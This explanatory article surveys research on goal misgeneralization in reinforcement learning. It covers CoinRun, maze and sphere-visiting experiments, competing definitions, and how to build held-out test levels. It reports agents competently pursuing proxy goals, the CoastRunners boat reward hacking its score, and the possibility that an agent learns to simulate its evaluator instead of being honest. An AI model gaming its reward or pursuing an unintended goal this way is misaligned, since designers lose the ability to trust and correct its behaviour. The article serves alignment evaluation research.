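# Separating capability generalization from goal generalization in held-out game environments

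## How an agent can keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal

CoinRun is a platform video game in which an agent, a program that learns to play by trial and error, starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

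The agent had kept its skills, but the goal had not carried over. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In a new environment, the agent acts competently but towards a goal other than the intended one, which is the goal the designers want and training rewards. In a capability failure, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. An agent that dies at the first obstacle gets the same score as one that runs past the coin, because neither collects it, so it is impossible to tell the two failures apart by score alone.

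An agent's "goal" is shorthand for the outcome its behaviour reliably brings about, and the term need not imply that the program wants anything. Langosco and colleagues accordingly refer to the reward the agent "appears to optimize".

### Rewards, episodes and levels

Agents like this one learn by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen) and takes an action, and the game returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The policy, here a neural network, maps observations to actions. Each episode begins in a starting state and ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, for instance by touching the coin. The return is the total reward over an episode, and training adjusts the network to increase the expected return.

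Many algorithms count later rewards for less. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, writes the return from step *t* onwards as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so training favours the short route. A related quantity is regret, the best return possible in a level minus the return the agent got. It corrects for the fact that some levels offer less reward than others.

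In the tests relevant here, reward shapes the policy only during training. The network's parameters do not change afterwards, so if the coin is then moved, the agent sees something different and would earn a different reward, but it learns nothing from the change.

A level is one layout of a game. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of games in which a program generates a practically endless supply of levels. According to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a single number, the seed, determines the whole level, and the standard protocol is to train a policy on 200 levels and test it on the full range. Formally, such a game is a contextual Markov decision process, a family of related decision problems in which a hidden parameter, fixed for the episode, determines how the environment behaves and what rewards it gives.

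### Three things that "held out" can mean

Kirk and colleagues wrote their survey partly because much of the field tested agents in the same environments used for training. Policies that did very well there often did badly when the environment changed slightly. The remedy is a zero-shot test, which puts the agent in an environment it has never trained on and allows no further learning. But researchers differ widely in what they hold out of training.

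The mildest case is a held-out level, a new level from the training generator. Platforms and enemies are in new places, but every regularity of the generator still holds, so if it always puts the coin at the right-hand end, the coin is there in this level too. A good score on such levels is evidence that the agent learned to play rather than just memorising layouts. But the score can't show whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the right-hand end, because both goals require the same moves.

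Altered levels differ from the training levels in a way the agent has never seen, so in the survey's terms they come from a different distribution. The Distracting Control Suite, one of the benchmarks that Kirk and colleagues discuss, recolours objects and shifts the camera, which makes perception harder without changing the goal. Moving the coin leaves the running and jumping much the same but separates the coin from the right-hand end of the level. Only this second kind of change can show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end.

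An unseen game does not appear in training and has its own rules, objects and reward. The agent may lack the skills it needs, and it may also have no way of knowing what earns reward. Suppose an agent has learned to collect coins and then plays a game in which collecting coins loses points. It will score badly whether it lacks the skills to play the new game or collects the coins skillfully. This makes low scores on unseen games the hardest to interpret.

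Kirk and colleagues argue against benchmarks that rely entirely on random level generation, because such benchmarks limit how precise an experiment can be. They recommend combining generated levels with factors that the experimenter controls. This advice is nearly essential for telling skills from goals, because a new seed changes the whole layout at once but may never change the one regularity the experimenter needs to vary.

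### One picture of each failure

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, describes both failures in the same game. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert bot is also present and visits the spheres in that order, and the agent learns that following the expert earns reward.

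The researchers produced a capability failure by flipping the agent's view of the world, which left the agent stuck. They then produced goal misgeneralization by keeping the view unchanged and replacing the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert as ably as it had followed the expert and accumulated penalties. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) points out that the agent did this even though it could observe that its reward was negative.

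Anyone who watches the two agents move can see the difference, but in a table of average returns both just score badly. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, had earlier proposed treating generalization as having two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment, instead of the usual one. Mikulik acknowledges that the single axis has a clear metric, the gap between performance in training and performance outside it, while in 2019 there was no obvious way to measure the other two.

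### How a correct reward leaves the goal open

An agent trained on the right reward can still learn the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, gives a toy example. An agent trains in mazes where all the doors happen to be red, and it earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, that reward is equivalent to one that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, it might reliably go to a blue door, or just as reliably to the red objects. It might also fail to generalize at all, as the paper notes in a footnote.

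Reaching red things is a proxy goal here, meaning that it calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. The reward could not have favoured doors over redness, because any behaviour that earned a point under one rule also earned it under the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity".

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since an agent that has memorised a few sequences of moves will fail in a new level. Second, there must be a proxy that tracks the reward in training but not later. These conditions do not guarantee goal misgeneralization, which also depends on what is easy for the network and training algorithm to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn the proxy when the proxy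 uses simpler features than the intended goal or is achieved more often. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about food and love.

The first condition means that poorly trained agents can look free of goal misgeneralization in a test only because they lack the skill to display it.

### A badly written reward is a different fault

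The best-known misbehaving game agent is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, and it is not a case of goal misgeneralization. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who trained the agent, describe it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Human players see the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to the real objective and meant to make learning easier. In this game, the shaping reward made going in circles the best policy.

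The boat scored well on its training reward, but its designers had specified the wrong reward. This fault is called reward misspecification, and an agent's exploitation of it is called specification gaming or reward hacking. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scored poorly on the reward used to train it. Langosco and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish the two faults, and it yields a practical check: measure the training reward in the new environment. If the agent scores high and the designers are still unhappy with its behavior, they should examine the reward. If the agent scores low, they should examine whether its skill or its goal failed to generalize.

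*Goal Misgeneralization* uses the feedback during training to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. In specification gaming, some of that feedback rewards behaviour that the designers do not want. In goal misgeneralization, all of it is correct, but it covers too few kinds of situation to single out one goal. The CoinRun experimenters arguably misspecified the set of training levels, but the failure still counts as goal misgeneralization because the feedback on those levels was correct.

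Flawed rewards are harder to distinguish from goal misgeneralization when the reward comes from an evaluator who can make mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an agent that learns from such an evaluator's verdicts. The agent may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of learning to be honest, even if every verdict in training was correct. Whether to attribute this failure to the reward or to the generalization is then partly a matter of definition. This difficulty hardly comes up in a game like CoinRun, where the agent is rewarded only for touching the coin.

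### Why the difference matters

An agent whose skills have failed mostly stalls. That can be harmful where mistakes are dangerous, but the only risk Langosco and colleagues see is accidents due to incompetence. An agent that keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal can use them to reach states that an incompetent agent would almost never reach.

In the anti-expert game, an agent that follows the anti-expert does far worse than a random policy. A random policy hits some spheres in the right order by luck, but the anti-expert reliably leads the agent through them in the wrong order. Goal misgeneralization is not always this harmful. The CoinRun agent loses little beyond the coin, and it sometimes bumps into the coin on its way to the end of the level. How bad the outcome gets depends on how directly the proxy goal conflicts with the intended one.

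More skill can make a wrong goal more harmful. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with two learned components: one predicts the results of each action, and the other rates those results. Better predictions should reduce capability failures. But if the ratings are systematically wrong, better predictions also make the agent more competent at planning towards the wrong goal, so a method that normally improves generalization could do harm. The argument applies most clearly to agents with this structure. The CoinRun agent's network maps pixels directly to moves, and for such agents Ngo and colleagues offer the two-component picture as a source of intuitions. Mikulik concluded that, for some systems, being "totally confused" in a new situation would be preferable to being competent at the wrong thing.

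In a theoretical paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) grant that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, but establish conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective tends to end in catastrophe once capabilities are advanced enough. They study objectives that people specified badly, but the worry seems to apply to goals an agent learned in training too, since the damage comes from pursuing the goal, whatever its origin.

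### Where the distinction comes from

Public discussion of related concerns goes back at least to 2016. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished benign failures, where a system performs poorly because it cannot cope with a new situation, from malign ones, where it stays competent but serves an unintended goal. Hubinger and his co-authors observed in 2019 that a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They were writing about mesa-optimizers, which are learned systems that search for ways to achieve some objective. They used "inner alignment" to mean matching that objective to the training reward, and "outer alignment" to mean matching the reward to the designers' intentions. Mikulik's note came out of the same collaboration and linked its two failure modes to Christiano's.

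These arguments had no experiments behind them until 2021, when *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, reported the first explicit demonstrations of what it called "objective robustness failures". The 2022 version adopted Shah's term, goal misgeneralization, partly to prevent confusion with reward misspecification. It also dropped the link to mesa-optimization, because an agent can misgeneralize its goal without running any internal search.

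The 2022 meaning of misgeneralization is still in use, but the research question has broadened. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats misgeneralization as one of several outcomes and examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict the goal it will pursue elsewhere. Its experiments cover more than 100 training pipelines, with over 250 unfamiliar environments for each.

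## Choosing a definition that a test can apply

An evaluator with ten thousand recorded episodes can't watch them all and needs a rule for telling goal misgeneralization from capability failure. Researchers have proposed rules that sometimes give different results. These rules use different evidence: how well a goal explains the agent's moves, what the agent can quickly learn to do, what each level rewards, and how the agent reacts when it gets the outcome without having to work for it.

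### Whether a goal explains the moves

Langosco and colleagues built their definition on earlier work about when it makes sense to describe something as having a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explaining a system by its mechanism from explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned that contrast into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a "device" by a rule from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by what it optimises. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its path better than a wish to reach the ground does. A network that plays Go well is an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while the network's weights are a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

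For game agents, the thing to explain is a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Langosco and colleagues compare its probability under two mixtures:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here R ranges over candidate reward functions, d ranges over devices (plain policies), and each η is a prior, the weight a candidate gets before any evidence. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. If its reward is low and p_dev(τ) is higher on average, it shows a capability failure. Bayes' rule also gives a ranking of the candidate goals, since the posterior weight of R is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

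The researchers tested this in a 20-by-20 gridworld with four possible moves. Every accessible square is a candidate goal with equal prior weight. An agent with a given goal takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so it doesn't require an estimate of the agent's error rate. If an agent makes ten moves, each the only best move towards one particular square, averaging (1 − ε)¹⁰ gives 1/11. With 100 candidate squares, the prior reduces this to 1/1,100, a negative log-likelihood of 7.0, where lower values mean better explanations. If the agent chose its moves at random, the same ten moves would have a probability of about one in a million, or 13.9 on the same scale.

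Langosco and colleagues report these values for four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Reported probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

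If agents and devices start out equally likely, the probability of "agent" is 1 / (1 + e^(a − d)), where a and d are the numbers in the two middle columns. For the behaviour that ignores the moved goal, a − d is −15.9, so the trajectory is about eight million times more likely under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. Because its reward is low, this behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization. For the random mover, a − d is 3, so the trajectory is about 20 times more likely under the device mixture, and the behaviour counts as a capability failure.

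The paper prints the last figure as 0.0674, but a difference of 3 gives a probability of 0.047. The verdict is the same with either value. Rounding is enough to explain the mismatch, because two numbers that round to 72 and 69 can differ by anything between 2 and 4, and a probability of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of 2.63. A misprint for 0.0474 would also fit. An unequal prior is an unlikely reason, because the appendix gives uniform priors over goals and over devices, mentions no separate prior for agents against devices, and follows the method of Orseau and colleagues, who give each side one half.

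The "device" verdict for the random mover is much weaker than the others, though. The random mover takes up to 50 random steps unless it happens upon a familiar route, and 50 random choices among four moves have a negative log-likelihood of about 69. Neither mixture predicts this behaviour better than chance, so "device" here means little more than that assuming a goal doesn't help predict the moves.

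The check is also narrow because the researchers scripted all four behaviours. It shows that the formula sorts clean examples correctly, but not how it would do on a trained network. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also left out the 2018 method's allowance for agents that switch goals partway through an episode, so an agent that abandons one target for another will look less goal-directed than it is.

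The result also depends on which devices the evaluator admits. In the gridworld, a device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it. If an evaluator admits every computable device, some will contain an interpreter that can run any agent. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that interpreter to the description, which limits the advantage the agent explanation can have over the device explanation.

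### Retained skills and quick tuning

DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* gives a definition that doesn't use likelihoods and that covers language models and image classifiers as well as game agents. An example must meet three conditions. The model behaves well in training but badly in a zero-shot test. It still shows clear skills in the new setting. And it scores close to the optimum there on some non-trivial task, which the evaluator can then name as its goal.

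The formal definition also requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not have. A model is capable if tuning it to do the task well, for example by rewording the prompt or training it a little more, would be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. A model that fails this condition has a capability failure in the paper's terms, even if it is competently doing something else.

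For a game agent, an evaluator could copy the network, train the copy on a few altered levels with the intended reward, and train a fresh network on the same levels. If the copy learns to fetch the coin in a small fraction of the time the fresh network takes, the agent was already capable of fetching it. The paper doesn't set this fraction. It calls its notion of capability provisional, and an appendix describes the meaning of "quick tuning" as a "thorny question". The appendix avoids the question by using the example of a flight-booking assistant that ranks flights by three weights, for cost, stops and night travel. Tuning changes only these weights, so the assistant can learn to pick the most expensive flight but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because no weight refers to daytime legs. A neural network has no such obvious boundary between what tuning can and can't teach it.

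The comparison is also harder to interpret for a game agent, because the copy starts out able to run and jump, which would speed up learning almost any task in the game. If the copy learns faster than the fresh network, that is therefore weak evidence that the agent could already recognise and approach a coin.

It can also be hard to specify which goal to attribute to an agent. In Monster Gridworld, one of the paper's environments, an agent earns 1 for each apple, loses 1 whenever a monster hits it, and can pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though it still collected some apples. The paper places its goal "in the middle of the spectrum" between the intended goal and always preferring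 shields. An evaluator can say that the agent values shields at some fraction of an apple, but choosing that fraction after the test can make a lot of behaviour look close to optimal. The definition relies on the term "non-trivial" to rule this out but doesn't define it.

### What each level rewards

An evaluator can avoid some of this trouble by fixing the candidate goals in advance and working out what each one requires in each level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the relevant kinds of level to prove theorems about training objectives, but the definitions are just as useful for testing.

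Let V^R(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal R, and let R̃ be the proxy goal. By their Definition 1, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ)

By Definition 2, a level is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing" if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal:

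argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊈ {π : V^R(π; θ) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − C}

The constant C is zero or more and sets how much loss counts.

For a mouse in a maze, the intended goal might be to reach the cheese and the proxy goal to reach the top-left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is down a side passage, the level is distinguishing, because a mouse can take the best route to the corner without reaching the cheese. If the cheese is on the only route to the corner and play continues after the mouse eats it, the level is non-distinguishing even though the cheese has moved, because any mouse that heads for the corner as fast as it can also gets the cheese as fast as it can. If there are two equally short routes to the corner and the cheese is on one of them, some corner-seeking mice get it and others don't. The word "possibly" is needed because such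 a level can reveal that a mouse is seeking the corner, but won't if that mouse happens to take the route with the cheese.

When C = 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing, but a larger C leaves some levels in neither class. For example, a level might have ten coins worth 0.1 each, with nine in a tunnel that leads to the right-hand end and one up a ladder. Ignoring discounting, an agent whose only goal is to reach the end misses one coin, so its return is 0.1 below the maximum. Its policy is not optimal, so the level isn't non-distinguishing, but with C = 0.2 the loss is too small to make the level distinguishing. An evaluator would do best to leave such levels out of the test.

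These definitions classify levels, so judging an agent takes a second step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues diagnose goal misgeneralization when an agent earns a high true return on non-distinguishing levels, but a high proxy return and a low true return on distinguishing ones. All three returns are easy to measure, but the evaluator has to name the proxy beforehand. An agent with some third goal, such as staying close to the left wall, may earn low true and proxy returns on the distinguishing levels and be mistaken for incompetent.

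The evaluator also needs to know the best possible return. In their small mazes, the researchers could compute it exactly with a graph algorithm. A general-purpose alternative is to use the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level, but this estimate is too low if the agent has never found a good solution. In their Keys and Chests game, keys open chests and only opening chests earns reward. The estimates were poor in the game's distinguishing levels, because chests are scarce there and the agent rarely gets a high return by chance.

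### Giving the agent the outcome for free

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what an agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. An agent takes an action in order to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, a person who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were sure to grow anyway. The definition separates aims from side effects. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, and destroys a neighbour's car in the process, would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway.

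Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the definition for systems whose beliefs and preferences nobody can inspect. The test is whether the policy changes when the outcome is guaranteed. They apply it to CoinRun by considering what happens when the coin is directly in front of the agent. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the right-hand end, which shows that it intended to get the coin, while an agent trained with coins at that end keeps heading there, which shows that it did not intend to get the coin.

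This test requires only the ability to edit a level, not a reward function or a list of goals. In the game that Langosco and colleagues used for training, touching the coin ended the episode, so the evaluator has to let play continue past that point to see what the agent does next. Placing a coin straight ahead also only approximates a guaranteed coin, which the agent would get whatever it did.

A negative result also doesn't rule out the coin as one of the agent's reasons. An agent may run right both for the coin and for some other reason, in which case it will keep running after it has the coin. The full definition covers this case by using the smallest set of outcomes that together account for the policy. But even ten candidate outcomes have 1,024 subsets, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking all the relevant ones is infeasible. They conclude only that the coin alone was not a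 sufficient reason for running to the end.

Positive results can also mislead because the intervention may change more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It seems likelier that the added sentence told the model what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm, than that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make a bomb, as a naive reading would suggest. In a game, an object in an unfamiliar place might likewise disrupt an agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its goal.

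The behavioural version is equivalent to the original definition only for an agent that meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it picks a best policy under every intervention, and it must change its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses nearly the same standard for what it calls a robustly capable agent. No finite set of levels can establish that an agent meets this standard. An agent can meet it while pursuing a proxy goal, so the test still works when the goal has misgeneralized. A capability failure can invalidate the test, because a confused agent's behaviour may change after any edit, and the test would then attribute intentions to it. An evaluator should therefore establish that the agent's skills carried over to the held-out levels before testing what it intended.

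### One agent, four verdicts

In a hypothetical example, an agent trains on an empty 20-by-20 grid, where it starts at the left edge and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the same row. In the test, the coin is in another row, but the agent still moves 19 squares right along its own row, then keeps pushing against the wall. A copy of the agent takes as long as an untrained network to learn to fetch coins from other rows, because the agent never had to look for a coin or leave its row during training.

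The two likelihoods are close. If it is an agent heading for the last square of the row, its moves have a probability of 1/20 and its goal has a prior weight of 1/400, for a combined negative log-likelihood of 9.0. If it is a device that reacts to its last move and the cell ahead, the formula from Orseau and colleagues gives 1/4 for the first move and 1/1,330 for the other 18, or 8.6 in total. The probability of "agent" is therefore about 0.4, and the agent's reward is also low, so the verdict is capability failure. If the route had contained several turns, the device would have needed a more complicated rule, and the verdict would probably have been goal misgeneralization.

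The tuning criterion also makes this a capability failure, by a wide margin but for an unrelated reason: the agent can't quickly learn the intended task. Classifying the levels instead makes it goal misgeneralization, because a level with the coin in another row is distinguishing, and the agent earns the full proxy return there and none of the true return. The intervention test shows that the agent was not pursuing the coin. It does not show that the agent was pursuing the end of the row either, because the agent still pushes right when the evaluator starts it at the right-hand end.

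The disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "competent". The agent is fully competent at running right, which takes very little skill, but not at fetching a coin from another row. *Goal Misgeneralization* requires competence at the intended task, while the other definitions require only competence at whatever the agent is doing. An evaluator needs the stricter requirement to find out whether better goals alone would fix the agent, but the looser one is enough to judge what the agent might do with its existing skills.

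When a program generates the levels, classifying them is the best place to start, because the returns are easy to count and the best return can often be computed. The main weakness of this method is that a high proxy return doesn't show that the agent could have done the intended task, so the evaluator has to check that skill separately. The intervention test takes little enough work to use on any goal inferred from the returns. Comparing likelihoods makes most sense in small grids where nobody has a good guess at the proxy.

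### How low a "low" reward has to be

Langosco and colleagues require low reward and *Goal Misgeneralization* requires bad behaviour, but neither gives a threshold. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that Langosco and colleagues formalise goal-directedness but leave "low" undefined, and that *Goal Misgeneralization* specifies no reference value, although it plots a random policy for comparison in two of its examples.

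The gap matters because the best possible return differs between levels. Suppose an agent gets a return of 0.2 in two levels, and the best possible return is 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second, where the coin is very far away. Any fixed cut-off on the raw return treats the two results alike, though the agent did badly in the first level and perfectly in the second. Some of the test mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues had no solution, so even a flawless agent would have scored zero in them.

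Regret corrects for this. In symbols, it is

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

and in the two levels above it is 0.8 and 0. An evaluator can call a result low when regret exceeds C, the same constant that Definition 2 uses to classify levels. The cut-off then fits the levels, because in every C-distinguishing level at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy exceeds it. Nothing in the theory fixes the value of C, so the evaluator should choose it before looking at the results.

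Marklund and colleagues stress that regret cannot distinguish a useful but imperfect agent from a harmful one, because it measures distance from the best outcome. They propose comparing the agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. They are wary of the more common comparison with random actions, because random actions are harmless in some environments and destructive in others. Random play is still a convenient second reference in a simple game where it does little damage. In DeepMind's sphere-visiting game, for instance, it separates the agent that got stuck from the one that followed the anti-expert, though both had high regret.

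## Building test levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy

If a generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, none of its levels will be distinguishing, however many an evaluator draws. The evaluator has to build distinguishing levels on purpose. The published experiments mostly fit the following procedure:

1. List everything that went along with reward in training. In CoinRun, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall and a long way from the start.
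2. Turn each item into a candidate goal that a program could score, such as "reach the right-hand end" or "touch the wall".
3. Change one thing, so that pursuing one of these candidates no longer earns the reward.
4. Confirm that an agent with the intended goal can still succeed.
5. Confirm that success takes only skills the agent needed in training.

The list in step 1 is never complete. *Goal Misgeneralization* points out that a great many features stay fixed throughout any training run, and proposes measuring what fraction of them lead to the wrong goal when a test varies them. Until someone measures this, the best candidates to start with are simple features and features the agent encounters more often than the reward, since Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour these.

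It is easy to change too much in step 3. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a gridworld in which the goal was always in the top right corner during training and the lava never moved. The test levels moved both. An agent that dies in such a level may have been heading for the old corner, or it may have learned where the lava was instead of what lava looks like. The paper's method avoids this ambiguity because it produces policies as small decision trees, which a person can read. An evaluator with an ordinary neural network would need one set of levels that moves only the goal and another that moves only the lava.

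Step 5 rules out changes that damage perception. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose view they corrupted by altering the contrast. The coin was no harder to reach, but the agent could no longer interpret the screen. Recolouring an object or changing the background can accidentally cause the same failure.

### Moving the object

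Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. In the test levels, they placed the coin at a random accessible location, and the agent generally ran past it.

The result doesn't depend on one training recipe. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and their agents also ran to the end. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early account of the original project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) report that a CoinRun agent trained and published by other researchers behaved like theirs. Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers who had studied the published agent, commented that it had trained on an older version of CoinRun, which draws grey squares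 in the top left of the screen. The test levels came from a version without the squares, so the test included a change that jbkjr and Langosco hadn't planned. The agent evidently coped, but if it had failed, nobody could have told which change was responsible.

Moving only the coin still changes several things at once. The end of the level now has no coin, which the agent has never seen. The coin may also be on a high platform, so reaching it takes a detour that the agent never had to make in training. The DeepMind version reduces the second problem by choosing only the coin's horizontal position and letting it drop until it lands on something solid. But an agent running along the ground hits such a coin by accident more often, and the scoring has to account for that.

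Two rival explanations remain. The first is that the agent learned a different proxy, heading for the tall wall at the end rather than moving right. Langosco and colleagues raise this possibility, but a later test with a wall the agent could pass through favoured "move right". The second is that the agent doesn't recognise a coin away from its usual surroundings. It could collect every coin in training without learning to identify one, so the test requires a skill it may never have acquired. Whether that counts as a wrong goal or a missing skill depends on the definition, so careful coin placement can't settle it.

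The same researchers made a similar change in Maze, a Procgen game in which a mouse looks for cheese. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner and tested it with the cheese in random places. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This is better evidence of retained skill than a run to the right, because the mouse had to find a route through each new maze. But Kruskal's algorithm, which generates these mazes, leaves exactly one route between any two squares. When the cheese is on the route to the corner, a mouse heading only for the corner will eat it too.

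Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt this game on a 13-by-13 grid, with the cheese usually in the top left corner. In what is probably the cleanest example of changing one thing, they fixed the walls and the mouse's starting square and made 122 levels that differed only in the cheese's position. Plotting an agent's return for each position gives a map of where it succeeds. Some agents fetched the cheese from much of the maze but had "blind spots", so on a test with only a few cheese positions, they could easily have passed or failed by luck.

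### Splitting two cues

If the rewarded object has two features that always occur together, an evaluator can separate them by offering two objects with one feature each. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random part of the maze. In the test, they replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red line, and the mouse went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102).

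That figure leaves out episodes in which the mouse had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The paper doesn't mention also excluding mazes in which the gem blocked the way to the line. Such mazes must turn up regularly, because there is only one route between any two squares, and a mouse heading for the line would have touched the gem first in all of them. The 89 percent figure may therefore overstate the preference for the gem.

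A more serious problem is that the mouse often couldn't see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes this leaves each square two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in only about 20 percent. The gem was also a slightly different shade of yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

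They rebuilt the test to remove these differences. The new mazes were 5 by 5, the objects had pure colours, and there were no dead ends, so neither object could block the way to the other. Touching either object ended the episode. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so visibility alone did not explain the original result.

A preference for colour over shape doesn't quite explain the behaviour either. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents chose the line. Their explanation is that a screen makes yellow from red and green, which the network receives as separate channels. A yellow line appears in both, so an agent can learn to find it through either. An agent that relies on the green channel detects a green line well and a red line badly. In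 a simpler version with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how agents chose between the gem and the red line. This leaves room for other factors, and the researchers found a few agents that did seem to respond to shape.

Researchers disagree about whether the original test had a right answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose description swaps the gem and the line, think it did. They say that the training object earned reward because of its shape, so the designers intended the agent to follow shape. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco took the opposite view of an earlier version, which used a yellow gem in training and a yellow star and a red gem in the test. They wrote that there was "no straightforward generalization of the training reward", so the outcome depended on the network's built-in tendencies. The 2022 paper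 makes the answer conditional, calling the behavior goal misgeneralization if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". Ramanauskas and Şimşek say much the same.

The 2021 view seems better. The training reward was for reaching a yellow line, and neither test object is a yellow line. Taken literally, that reward is zero for both objects, so every policy is equally good and the level is non-distinguishing by Definition 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. It becomes distinguishing only if someone decides that "line" mattered rather than "yellow", and nothing in the training setup favoured that choice. The test therefore measures a preference between shape and colour. Such preferences are worth measuring, and they vary. In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, shape tended to matter more than colour.

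An evaluator can make the intended goal clear by keeping the rewarded object in the test level. For instance, if the mouse was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, the level could contain a yellow line and a yellow gem that is closer to the mouse. A mouse that goes to the nearest yellow thing will then end up at the gem instead of the line.

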